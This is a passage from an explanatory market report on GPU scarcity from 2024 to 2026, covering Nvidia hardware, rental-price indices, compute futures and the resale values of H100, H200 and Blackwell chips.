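# Compute Scarcity and GPU Prices, 2024–2026: Rental Rates, Resale Values and Market Concentration

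## What is being bought, rented and resold?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The largest seller is Nvidia, an American company that calls its chips GPUs, or graphics processing units, because it first designed them to draw images on screens. Companies can buy GPUs new or second-hand, or rent them by the hour. Since 2023 buyers have repeatedly wanted more than sellers could supply, and prices have swung widely. The hourly rent of one common GPU, the H100, fell from a peak of around $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 by April 2026, as Belt and Thomas (2026) report in *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis. Nvidia's sales to data centers reached $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, more than double the year before, and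 its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

### Arithmetic, memory and networks

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding long rows and columns of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in order.

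Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the same multiplication without the nudging. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing models and chips together, explains that all the weights must move from memory to the arithmetic units for each token. Moving the weights takes longer than multiplying them, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time idle.

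This is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor on every frontier accelerator, matters so much. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the defining constraint is memory, rather than arithmetic or a shortage of compute (computing power). The review is about what limits the speed of a given chip, not how many chips buyers can get, so its conclusion is compatible with a market in which capacity sells out. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, with tens to hundreds of specialized sub-networks in place of one dense block. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that this increases both the memory a model needs and the traffic between chips.

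Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of the day, takes far more than one chip. A very large model might need roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so a single H100 would need some 3,200 years. A cluster of 32,768 of them, the size Nvidia uses in one of its comparisons, would need five weeks at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice. One chip also has too little memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 10 terabytes, so holding the weights alone takes 35 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, and training needs more memory for working data.

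The GPUs in such a cluster must also exchange results constantly, and one slow link leaves the rest idle. So a lab that wants to train a large model needs a large block of GPUs in one place, or in a few well-connected places, on a fast network and for the same weeks. It cannot combine single GPUs from a hundred sellers for the run. Inference is easier to spread out, since a few GPUs or one rack can serve a copy of the model independently.

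### Nvidia's generations

Nvidia names each generation of chips after a scientist: Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell, and now Vera Rubin. The shipping dates for the first three come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them. The speeds are peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic, calculated from Nvidia's specifications for every chip except the A100. The A100's speed is based on Epoch AI's conversion, which counts 147,645 A100s as 46,554 "H100-equivalents".

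| GPU | Generation | First shipped | Memory | Speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | June 2020 | 40 GB, later 80 GB | 0.3 |
| H100 | Hopper | By October 2022 | 80 GB | 1 |
| H200 | Hopper | 2024 | 141 GB | 1 |
| B200 | Blackwell | Late 2024 | 192 GB | 2.3 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | Mid-2025 | 278 GB usable | 2.3 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | By October 2026 | 288 GB | 4 |

The names GB200 and GB300 refer to systems that pair two Blackwell GPUs with one of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors.

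The H200 and the B300 are mostly memory upgrades. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16-bit precision, though it is 50% faster at 4-bit precision, a coarser number format that suits inference. Similarly, a Rubin GPU is nearly nine times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers but four times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also often quotes "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip zeros and are twice the ordinary ("dense") speed for the H100 and B200.

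Nvidia advertises larger gains than the table shows. It projects training up to four times faster on the H100 than on the A100, four times faster again on Blackwell racks than on the H100, and a quarter as many GPUs for the same job on Vera Rubin. Together, these imply a 64-fold gain in six years, while raw 16-bit arithmetic improved about 13-fold. Some of the difference is real, since networks and memory also got faster and training has moved toward coarser number formats, but some probably reflects Nvidia's choice of test model. For pricing, the table's last column is a conservative guide to how much work a buyer gets per hour.

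### A card, a server or a rack

"The price of a GPU" can refer to different products. Nvidia sells the H100 both as a card for ordinary servers and as a module mounted with three or seven others on a shared board. In an eight-module server, the GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's own link, NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the speed of a standard slot. The Blackwell generation added a larger unit, the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack whose 72 GPUs share 13.4 terabytes of memory and which software can use much like one giant GPU. Epoch AI finds that this rack is by far the most popular form of Blackwell.

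The price per GPU is higher for a complete server or rack than for the GPU alone because it includes other parts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU. For Blackwell, Epoch AI collects estimates of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 alone, along with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimated only $2.6 million for the same rack, so the uncertainty is wide. Comparing the resale price of a single GPU with the per-GPU price of a server overstates the loss in value.

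### From the factory to the lab

Nvidia owns no chip factories. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel outlined its supply chain: Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung; a builder in Taiwan then assembles the racks.

To make a B200 GPU, TSMC prints circuits onto a 12-inch silicon wafer and cuts it into bare pieces of silicon called dies. Epoch AI puts the cost of a printed wafer at $17,000. Each B200 uses two dies of about 800 square millimeters, and Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of dies that large work. TSMC then mounts the two dies and the memory stacks side by side on one base, in a process called CoWoS. If the finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost. Packages that pass go to server builders such as Dell and Supermicro.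 Chip factories and memory plants take years to expand, so GPU supply cannot adjust to demand from one quarter to the next.

The finished B200 most likely goes to a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud and internet companies that buy chips on their own balance sheets. Epoch AI counts five: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products, or 56%. The other $47.5 billion went to industrial companies, other enterprises and smaller AI clouds, and sales to this group had nearly tripled in a year. This group includes the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda whose main business is renting out GPUs. The five hyperscalers held 71% of all AI computing power in late 2025 by Epoch AI's count, more than their share of Nvidia's sales, partly because Google and Amazon also design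 their own accelerators.

Companies often use GPUs that other companies own. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, rent much of what they use. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes labs signing four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 GPUs. Sometimes a hyperscaler rents the cluster from a neocloud and sublets it to the lab, an arrangement the neocloud's lenders like because of the hyperscaler's credit rating. SemiAnalysis had also heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. Because owners and users often differ, Epoch AI now publishes one count of who owns AI chips and, since September 2026, another of who uses them.

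### Three prices

The purchase price is what the first buyer pays Nvidia or a server builder for a new chip. Nvidia does not publish it. Epoch AI suspects that the last flagship product with an official price was a server of eight A100s, listed at $199,000 in 2020. The best evidence for Hopper prices is a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million of these GPUs outside China. That works out to $25,000 each. Huang's figures look rounded, and Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's accounts suggests a price closer to $30,000.

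The rental price is what a user pays for one GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Large customers negotiate it privately, often in multi-year contracts, so the prices on a provider's website are a poor guide to what they pay. The resale price is what a buyer pays for a used GPU, server or rack.

Rent ties the three together. An owner can keep a GPU and collect rent, or sell it and let somebody else collect. A sensible buyer will therefore pay about as much as the GPU can still earn:

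V = Σ H × (rₜ − cₜ) / (1 + i)ᵗ + S, summed over the years t = 1 to n

Here V is the value of the GPU today, H the hours it is rented out per year, rₜ the hourly rent in year t, cₜ the hourly running cost (electricity, cooling, space, staff), i the interest rate, and S its scrap value. The sum stops at year n, when rent no longer covers running costs.

SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The extra 65 cents comes to about $5,700 a year for a GPU rented around the clock. If buyers expected the increase to last three years, then at 15% interest it would add about $13,000 to the value of an H100, around half of what Nvidia charged for a new one. Higher rents also raise n, because an old GPU covers its running costs for longer.

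Buyers may not expect today's rents to last. A new generation of GPUs arrives roughly every two years and does more work per hour, which normally lowers the rent of older ones. Resale prices therefore depend on expected future rents, and today's rent is only a clue to those. Lenders have the same difficulty, and Belt and Thomas describe them as guessing at depreciation and therefore lending cautiously.

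Purchase prices also affect rents. When memory became much more expensive in early 2026, server builders raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. According to SemiAnalysis, some operators then delayed or dropped planned clusters, and the missing capacity pushed rents up further.

### Two meanings of "above cost"

People often say that GPUs sell "above cost", and they can mean two quite different things.

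Nvidia charges more for a chip than it costs to make. Epoch AI, in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, estimates that the memory costs $2,900, the packaging $1,100, losses from failed packages about $1,000 and the two processor dies $900, with smaller components making up the rest. At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production cost, is around 80%, which means the price is about five times the cost. The estimate leaves out research and design, on which Nvidia spends heavily. The memory and wafer figures are what Nvidia pays, so they include its suppliers' profits. Nvidia also sells many of its GPUs inside servers and racks, where margins are probably lower. It reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026.

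The other meaning is that an owner resells a chip for more than they paid. The resale premium is the difference between the resale price and the owner's acquisition cost, regardless of what the chip cost to produce. Nvidia sold 40 GB A100s at a profit, but the people reselling them took a heavy loss. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about building a working AI system from discarded hardware, found them on eBay at about $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below their launch price.

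Buyers also pay different prices for the same GPU model. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's partners sold H100s for $30,000 to $40,000 at the peak of the 2023 shortage, when one analyst put the production cost at about $3,100. At a resale price of $35,000, more than eleven times that estimate, a buyer who had paid $25,000 would have made $10,000, while one who had paid a partner $40,000 would have lost $5,000.

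In a shortage, Nvidia's margin and the owner's resale premium come at each other's expense. Suppose a B200 costs $6,400 to make, Nvidia sells it for $35,000, and the buyer could resell it the next day for $40,000. Nvidia takes $28,600 of the $33,600 gap between production cost and market value, and leaves $5,000 to the buyer. If Nvidia raised its price to $40,000, the resale premium would disappear and Nvidia's margin would be as large as the market allowed.

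## How have rental prices moved, and how well are they measured?

Cloud companies rent out GPUs for anything from an hour to five years, and the hourly price depends heavily on how long the customer commits. SemiAnalysis divides the market into three segments. Short-term rentals last less than three months and include on-demand rental, where the customer pays a posted price and can leave at any time, and spot rental, where the provider rents out spare capacity cheaply and can take it back. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Long-term contracts run for four or five years, and frontier labs dominate them.

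Contracts of six months or more account for most of the market. Neoclouds like them because they buy GPUs with borrowed money, and lenders offer better terms when a customer has committed to rent for the length of the loan. One large contract also takes less sales work than dozens of small ones. The labs get a whole cluster at once and a say in how the provider designs the storage and network. The two sides privately negotiate the price, prepayment, length and start date, so posted prices mostly reflect the smaller, short-term segment.

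SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive to shortages. Smaller AI companies rent on these terms, and large labs do too when their own clusters are full. When labs renew their contracts on old H100s, fewer GPUs return to the one-year market and the price rises for other customers.

Providers leave on-demand prices unchanged until too many GPUs sit idle or none are left, then change them in one step. Microsoft's Azure has charged $6.98 an hour for a single H100 since March 2024, through a slump and a shortage, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Amazon lowered its H100 price by 44% in a single cut in June 2025. China's market shows the same pattern. On one morning in October 2026, 18 of the 19 rental indices in Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* had not moved, while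 the lowest price for A100s around Shanghai had risen 8.6%.

For on-demand rental, SemiAnalysis therefore recommends watching utilization, the share of GPUs that customers are renting. Ornn, which publishes a GPU price index and also brokers rentals, found in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that customers were renting 74% of the A100s listed by on-demand providers on March 1, 2026, and 90% on September 1. Providers listed 13% more A100s over the same period, so the number on rent rose by about 37%. The price rose by 20%, so price alone would have understated the growth in rentals.

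### How the trackers work

Several firms reduce thousands of quotes and deals to one number per chip. They start from different kinds of prices.

Ornn bases its Compute Price Index only on completed deals, and Ornn and Intercontinental Exchange say it was the first index to do so (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Completed deals are better evidence of rental prices than advertised rates, but the index can include only the deals Ornn sees. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Ornn's brokerage sends spare capacity from neoclouds and data centers to startups that want short contracts, so the index probably leans toward short rentals and smaller customers.

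Silicon Data, a pricing-data company, collects prices from a wider range of sources, about 100 in all, including clouds, brokers and marketplaces. It adjusts them for differences between offers, including the type of network link, cluster size, location and measured machine performance (Silicon Data, 2025). It publishes separate indices for hyperscalers and neoclouds. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a third-party guide from mid-2026, puts the H100 at about $2.60 an hour at neoclouds and $7.40 at hyperscalers.

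*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), from the research firm AIMultiple, covers only the prices that 75 providers post, leaving out any that a customer has to ask for or negotiate.

SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of H100 rental prices. The first is a one-year contract price, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles and checks it against transactions, some of which it arranged itself. The second is an hourly composite, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines the contract survey results with prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers.

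Weighting matters almost as much as the choice of prices. SemiAnalysis builds its composite from one price per provider per hour and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds or marketplaces. Sarı takes the median of each provider's weekly prices over a month and then the median across providers, so a startup with a few hundred GPUs counts as much as Amazon.

The most fully documented method belongs to an index that is still a draft, CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026). It averages on-demand quotes from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces and excludes hyperscalers:

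G = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here qᵢ is a quoted price and wᵢ its weight. Every quote starts with equal weight, but each provider's share of the total weight is capped at 25%, and any excess is redistributed to the other providers. Suppose one marketplace has 60 H100 quotes at $2 and four neoclouds have 10 quotes each at $4. A plain average gives $2.80. With the cap, the marketplace counts for a quarter of the total and the average is $3.50, which is 25% higher for the same quotes.

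Trackers also need rules for missing prices and sudden price changes. If a provider's data feed fails for an hour, SemiAnalysis carries the last price forward for a limited time. It also adjusts the composite so that adding or losing a provider does not shift it. CF Benchmarks carries a price forward for 24 hours and then drops it. If fewer than five providers remain, it republishes the previous value. Sarı uses the listings available each month, so a median can change because the list of providers changed.

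SemiAnalysis rejects any price that moves implausibly far in one step. CF Benchmarks sets the limit at 33% and leaves a provider out until its price is within 30% of the median of the others. These rules are a sensible guard against typing errors, but they can also discard real price changes, because on-demand prices normally move in jumps. IntuitionLabs reports that Lambda charged $2.99 per GPU for an eight-H100 server in 2025 and $3.99 in October 2026. If Lambda had raised all its H100 prices by that much in one step, the 33.4% increase would have been just enough for CF Benchmarks to exclude it.

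Published price histories can also change. Silicon Data recalculated past values when it updated its A100 and H100 indices in December 2025, so two analysts who downloaded the same series in different months may have different numbers.

Futures contracts may soon settle on several of these indices. In May 2026 CME Group, the largest American futures exchange, announced contracts on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices, and its rival Intercontinental Exchange announced contracts on Ornn's. These contracts would pay out in cash. A neocloud that expects to rent out 1,000 H100s could sell futures at $2.60 an hour, and if the index fell to $2.00, the other side would pay it the 60-cent difference for each GPU-hour, or about $430,000 for a 30-day month. This protects the neocloud only if the index follows the rent its own customers pay.

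Newcomer reports that CME had aimed to start trading on October 5, but that neither exchange had regulatory approval by November. The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission had asked for public comments on compute futures, a process that could settle whether GPU-hours are standardized enough for a futures market. CF Benchmarks wrote its draft with perpetual contracts in mind. These are futures with no end date and are common in cryptocurrency trading.

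Most of the firms that measure these prices also have an interest in the market. SemiAnalysis helps labs find GPUs. Ornn earns money as a broker, and a16z crypto, a fund of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led Ornn's first funding round. Silicon Data is not a broker, but its backers include DRW and Jump Trading, the kind of trading firms that would deal in the futures. There is no sign that any of them has distorted its numbers, but it is still useful that they collect their data separately.

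### The H100 from 2023 to April 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest detailed history of rental prices. The table shows some of its H100 figures, in dollars per GPU-hour. The last column gives the midpoint of the contract range.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
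| January–March 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
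| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The size of the price drop depends on the measure. The composite fell 58% between late 2023 and July 2025, while the one-year contract price fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025. Belt and Thomas report a peak and a low that imply a 75% drop. The 2023 shortage was worst for people who wanted GPUs at short notice. In late 2023, customers who signed one-year contracts paid less than half the composite price.

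The composite fell 16% between the second quarter of 2025 and July, one of its sharpest falls, while one-year contracts fell only 5%. Amazon's 44% price cut came in early June, so the difference is probably due to the extra weight SemiAnalysis gives to hyperscalers.

The two measures then diverged. From October 2025 to March 2026 the one-year price rose 38%, while the composite stayed within a few cents of $2.80. The composite therefore did not reflect the tightest market since 2023.

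This is largely because the composite relies on short-term prices, which providers were slow to change. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so providers could have charged more and still rented out everything they had, but most waited. In the May edition of his survey, Sarı still found posted prices for the H100, H200 and A100 in a narrow band.

The composite's rules probably flattened it further. When the cheapest providers sell out, the next customer has to rent from a more expensive one, but SemiAnalysis designed the composite not to move when a provider drops out. It also phases in each new survey result gradually. SemiAnalysis does not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these effects contributed. Hyperscalers' list prices probably did not cause the flattening. They were around $7, too high to have much weight in an average of $2.80, and SemiAnalysis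 says it prefers prices that move. The hyperscaler prices in the composite are more likely spot or discounted rates.

The one-year price was 40% below the composite in October 2025 but only 16% below it in March 2026. Providers had been offering large discounts to get customers to commit, and by March they no longer had to. They could also demand bigger prepayments and longer terms, and choose the start dates that suited them. Hourly prices don't reflect these conditions, so even the contract survey understates how much worse the deal had become for customers.

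For a company that needed H100s in March 2026, the one-year price was a more realistic guide than the composite, because almost nothing was available to rent at the composite price. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers had none left.

### The spring surge and the dip in May

Spot prices started rising later than contract prices but then rose faster. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian technology site's account of Ornn's data, reports that Ornn's H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, and dates the H100's rise to early May. The B200 rose earlier, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on Ornn's index, an increase of 114%, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). Its premium over the older H200 had shrunk to 28 cents in November 2025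 and was $1.80 by April.

Other sources differ widely on B200 prices that spring. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon, while its own B200 composite was $3.68 in April. On Silicon Data's index, the B200 rose 24% in March and the H100 barely moved. Tunguz also found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive providers had more than doubled since September, with some still renting out B200s for little more than an H200. When providers' prices differ this much, an average depends mostly on which providers it includes.

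Tunguz believes that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, while SemiAnalysis believes that publicly posted prices follow contracts. They are talking about different prices, since Ornn's index records deals and SemiAnalysis is criticizing advertised prices. But the H100 is a problem for Tunguz's view, because its contract price began to climb at the turn of the year, when its price on Ornn's index was falling. A neocloud that hedged its H100 contracts with Ornn-based futures that winter would have seen the two move in opposite directions. Tunguz could still be right about the B200.

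In late May some trackers showed a sharp drop and others showed none. The *Silicon Index* guide reports that Ornn's H100 price spiked to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose steadily to $2.64. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports a smaller spike and drop, with an Ornn derivatives product peaking at $2.94 on May 25 and then falling 3% to 9%. Ornn's H200 price fell by about a quarter from its late-May peak.

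According to the guide, Ornn's index probably measures a narrower slice of the market and so reacts more to individual deals. That is plausible, though the guide exists to promote Silicon Data's index. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, attributed the difference to data sources and methods. The two indices ended up a cent apart, so the episode probably meant little for the market as a whole, though it would have mattered a great deal to a trader whose contract settled on one index that week.

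On October 23, Sternstein (2026) reported in *Charts of the Week*, an a16z newsletter, that every GPU Ornn tracks, including the A100, cost more to rent than in January. He also used Ornn's data to compare each price with where it would have been if the GPU had lost value evenly over six years, and found prices 9% to 143% above that level. The Russian account mistakenly presents these percentages as increases since January: 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100.

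Asianet Newsable reports separate increases since January of about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, which fits Sternstein's wording. Sternstein shows the increases only in a chart, so these numbers are probably approximate readings from it. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'* cites a third figure for the H100, 45% since December, from the investment firm Social Capital. That figure starts from a different month and may use a different index.

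### The autumn rise

Posted prices caught up in the second half of the year. On October 1, Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price by 17%, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour. Between August and October, Runpod raised its price for an H100 in its more secure data centers from $3.29 to $3.99, and Amazon raised the price of H100 capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance from $5.19 to $5.97. These increases came more than six months after prices on one-year contracts began to rise, which supports SemiAnalysis' view that advertised prices lag.

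Even then, prices for the same chip varied widely between providers. In October, IntuitionLabs found on-demand H100 list prices per GPU-hour ranging from $1.99 on Runpod's marketplace of independent hosts to $12.29 on an eight-GPU Azure server. Part of the difference reflects better networks and service, and part reflects list prices that large customers do not pay.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of H100 rental prices in mid-October. Completed rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand prices from 34 providers was $3.53, 29% higher. The transaction measure gives more weight to larger rentals, and larger customers usually get better prices. The advertised measure counts nearly every provider once and includes offers that nobody may have accepted. The two measures also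 covered slightly different periods, but the gap is much too big for a few days to explain. A company budgeting from advertised prices would have set aside too much.

By late November the relationship had reversed for newer chips. The table compares Sarı's median posted on-demand prices with the "implied" prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

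| GPU | Posted on-demand, early November | Implied price, November 28 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | – |
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85 |

EconoTimes does not name the index behind the second column, but it is probably Ornn's or something derived from it. The best evidence is the H200 price, which rose 14.7% to $6.88 in the week to November 28, so it was about $6.00 on November 21. Between those dates, Sen cited an Ornn transaction price of $6.53 in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, which is consistent with that rise. The word "implied" leaves some doubt, because analysts often use it for a price calculated from a traded contract. In that case, the column shows traders' estimates and not an average of deals.

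Posted prices for the H100 were a third above the implied price, but those for the H200, B200 and B300 were 14% to 33% below it, so posted prices are not a reliable ceiling. When the market rises quickly, some providers still advertise old prices for GPUs they no longer have. In Sarı's survey, posted H200 prices ranged from $2.09 at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Azure. Only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available, but many others had an unknown status, so these percentages are at best a rough sign of scarcity.

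If the implied prices are Ornn's, the B200 cost about four times as much to rent in late November as in early March, and the H200 more than twice as much as in late April. The H100's price rose far less. By then an H200 rented for 2.3 times as much as an H100, although the two differ mainly in memory.

The A100's rental price has changed the least this year. It was flat around the turn of the year on Silicon Data's index and up modestly by October on Ornn's. Prices are lower in China, where Shanghai Metals Market's average for an 80 GB A100 around Shanghai was 6.77 yuan an hour, or about $1, compared with Sarı's median of $1.94.

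Long commitments remained far cheaper than spot rental. Shanghai Metals Market also reported an offer of 64 H200 servers in northwest China on a five-year contract at 22.92 yuan (about $3.40) per GPU-hour. This was a record for such contracts in its data, but half the late-November implied price. Ornn's analysts had estimated in August that a five-year H200 rental should cost 44% as much per hour as a one-month rental, compared with 60% for the H100 and 80% for the A100. The Chinese offer is reasonably close to the H200 estimate.

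### SpaceX's November price cut

On November 25, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small, short-term clusters of B200s and B300s from about $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. SpaceX owns large AI data centers and has become a major supplier of computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, notes that these were spot offers and that SpaceX's long-term contracts did not change. SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment.

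The shortage may have been starting to ease. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* ("The thirst for AI GPUs shows signs of cooling", 2026) reports that spare capacity had appeared in parts of Asia after new US restrictions on chip shipments. According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX plans to install newer Nvidia chips in 2027 and so has reason to fill its short leases quickly. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for some 50,000 H200s at about $5 an hour, well below Ornn's $6.53.

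The H200 offer is weaker evidence of cooling prices than it looks. It was for a huge block of chips to be delivered in early 2027, and both the size and the later delivery normally lower the price. The $5 offer is 77% of $6.53, but Ornn's August estimates imply that a one-year H200 contract should cost only 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract. Most of the gap may therefore reflect a longer lease, but the length of the lease on offer is unknown.

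New Street Research, an analyst firm, thought instead that SpaceX was moving small customers toward the rates that Anthropic and Google already had, and that prices were not collapsing. The implied prices partly support this view. SpaceX's old price of $15 was nearly 60% above the $9.52 for a B200 and almost 40% above the $10.85 for a B300. The new price of $10 to $12 is roughly the going rate, so the cut is weak evidence that the market itself was falling.

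On November 28, Musk said that rentals of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, and SpaceX's average price was rising (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying that prices are rising. But he also said he was trying to rent GB300s from other companies for his own chatbot, Grok, and wanted only systems that were already running, which would be strange if GPUs were in surplus.

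On December 4, SemiAnalysis announced that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November, and that for many contracts this was the first monthly decline it had seen, as IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports. This is better evidence of cooling than one provider's spot offer, because contracts cover most of the market and the figure covers a whole month. Weekly figures also show the B300 falling, by 5.7% in the week to November 28, but the B200 rose 4.7% that week and the H200 rose 14.7%. Any cooling in November was confined to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

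Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, has warned that GPU rents could go into "freefall" if supply overtakes demand, because renting out a chip that is already running costs little more than leaving it idle. One month's decline in one generation is much milder than that. A turn in the market will also be hard to spot if Musk is right that prices now move in different directions for small and large clusters. Posted prices and spot deals mostly involve small blocks of GPUs, so public trackers could show prices falling even as they rise for the labs, which rent most of the large clusters under private contracts.

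## Do high-end chips resell for more than their buyers paid?

Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* reports that in May 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared buying the company's GPUs to investing in art. Some chips did rise in value in some places. By September a used B200 was worth 58% more than its launch price, according to Silicon Data figures in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. In China, one seller that month asked about twice the US price for an H100 server, and by November sellers were asking at least five times the US price for B300 servers. But Silicon Data also found that the H100 was worth somewhat more than half its launch price after four years, and the A100 a quarter after about six. Most owners of those older chips outside China would probably have sold at a loss.

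Nearly all of this evidence is based on asking prices, which sellers do not always get. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) relies on forum posts and resellers' price ranges because eBay blocked its attempts to collect data on completed sales. What the first buyer paid is also uncertain, and IntuitionLabs attributes the wide differences between price guides mainly to the lack of a public list price.

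### The first shortage and the slump of 2025

During the first H100 shortage, used H100s cost more than new ones. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, writes that they traded for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when retailers charged $25,000 to $40,000. *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), by Barkr, a firm that values loan collateral, dates the peak to late 2023 and puts it at a little over $40,000. Barkr's date fits the rental market better, because SemiAnalysis' composite H100 rent fell 28% between late 2023 and the spring of 2024. Philpot does not say how many H100s sold for $50,000, and it may have been very few.

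A company that had bought GPUs from Nvidia for $25,000 to $30,000 each could make $10,000 to $15,000 per GPU by reselling them at $40,000, though most such companies wanted to use the chips.

By the end of 2025, H100s no longer resold for more than their buyers had paid. *Secondary GPU Markets* (2025), a guide from the infrastructure company Introl, put H100s with one to two years of use at 70% to 85% of the new price, and those with two to three years at 50% to 70%. With new H100s at $25,000 to $28,000, that implies resale prices from $12,500 to $23,800. In December a seller on Reddit offered three H100s for $18,000 each, still in their boxes and under the original warranty. Wear cannot explain that discount, so the market price of an unused H100, at least in small lots, had fallen well below what Nvidia had charged.

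Barkr's own price index is hard to square with a slump. It starts at 100 in July 2024, reaches 113.9 in June 2025, dips to 105.5 in December and hits a record 118.2 in March 2026. Barkr estimates it with a regression of roughly this form:

ln P = aₘ + dₜ + e

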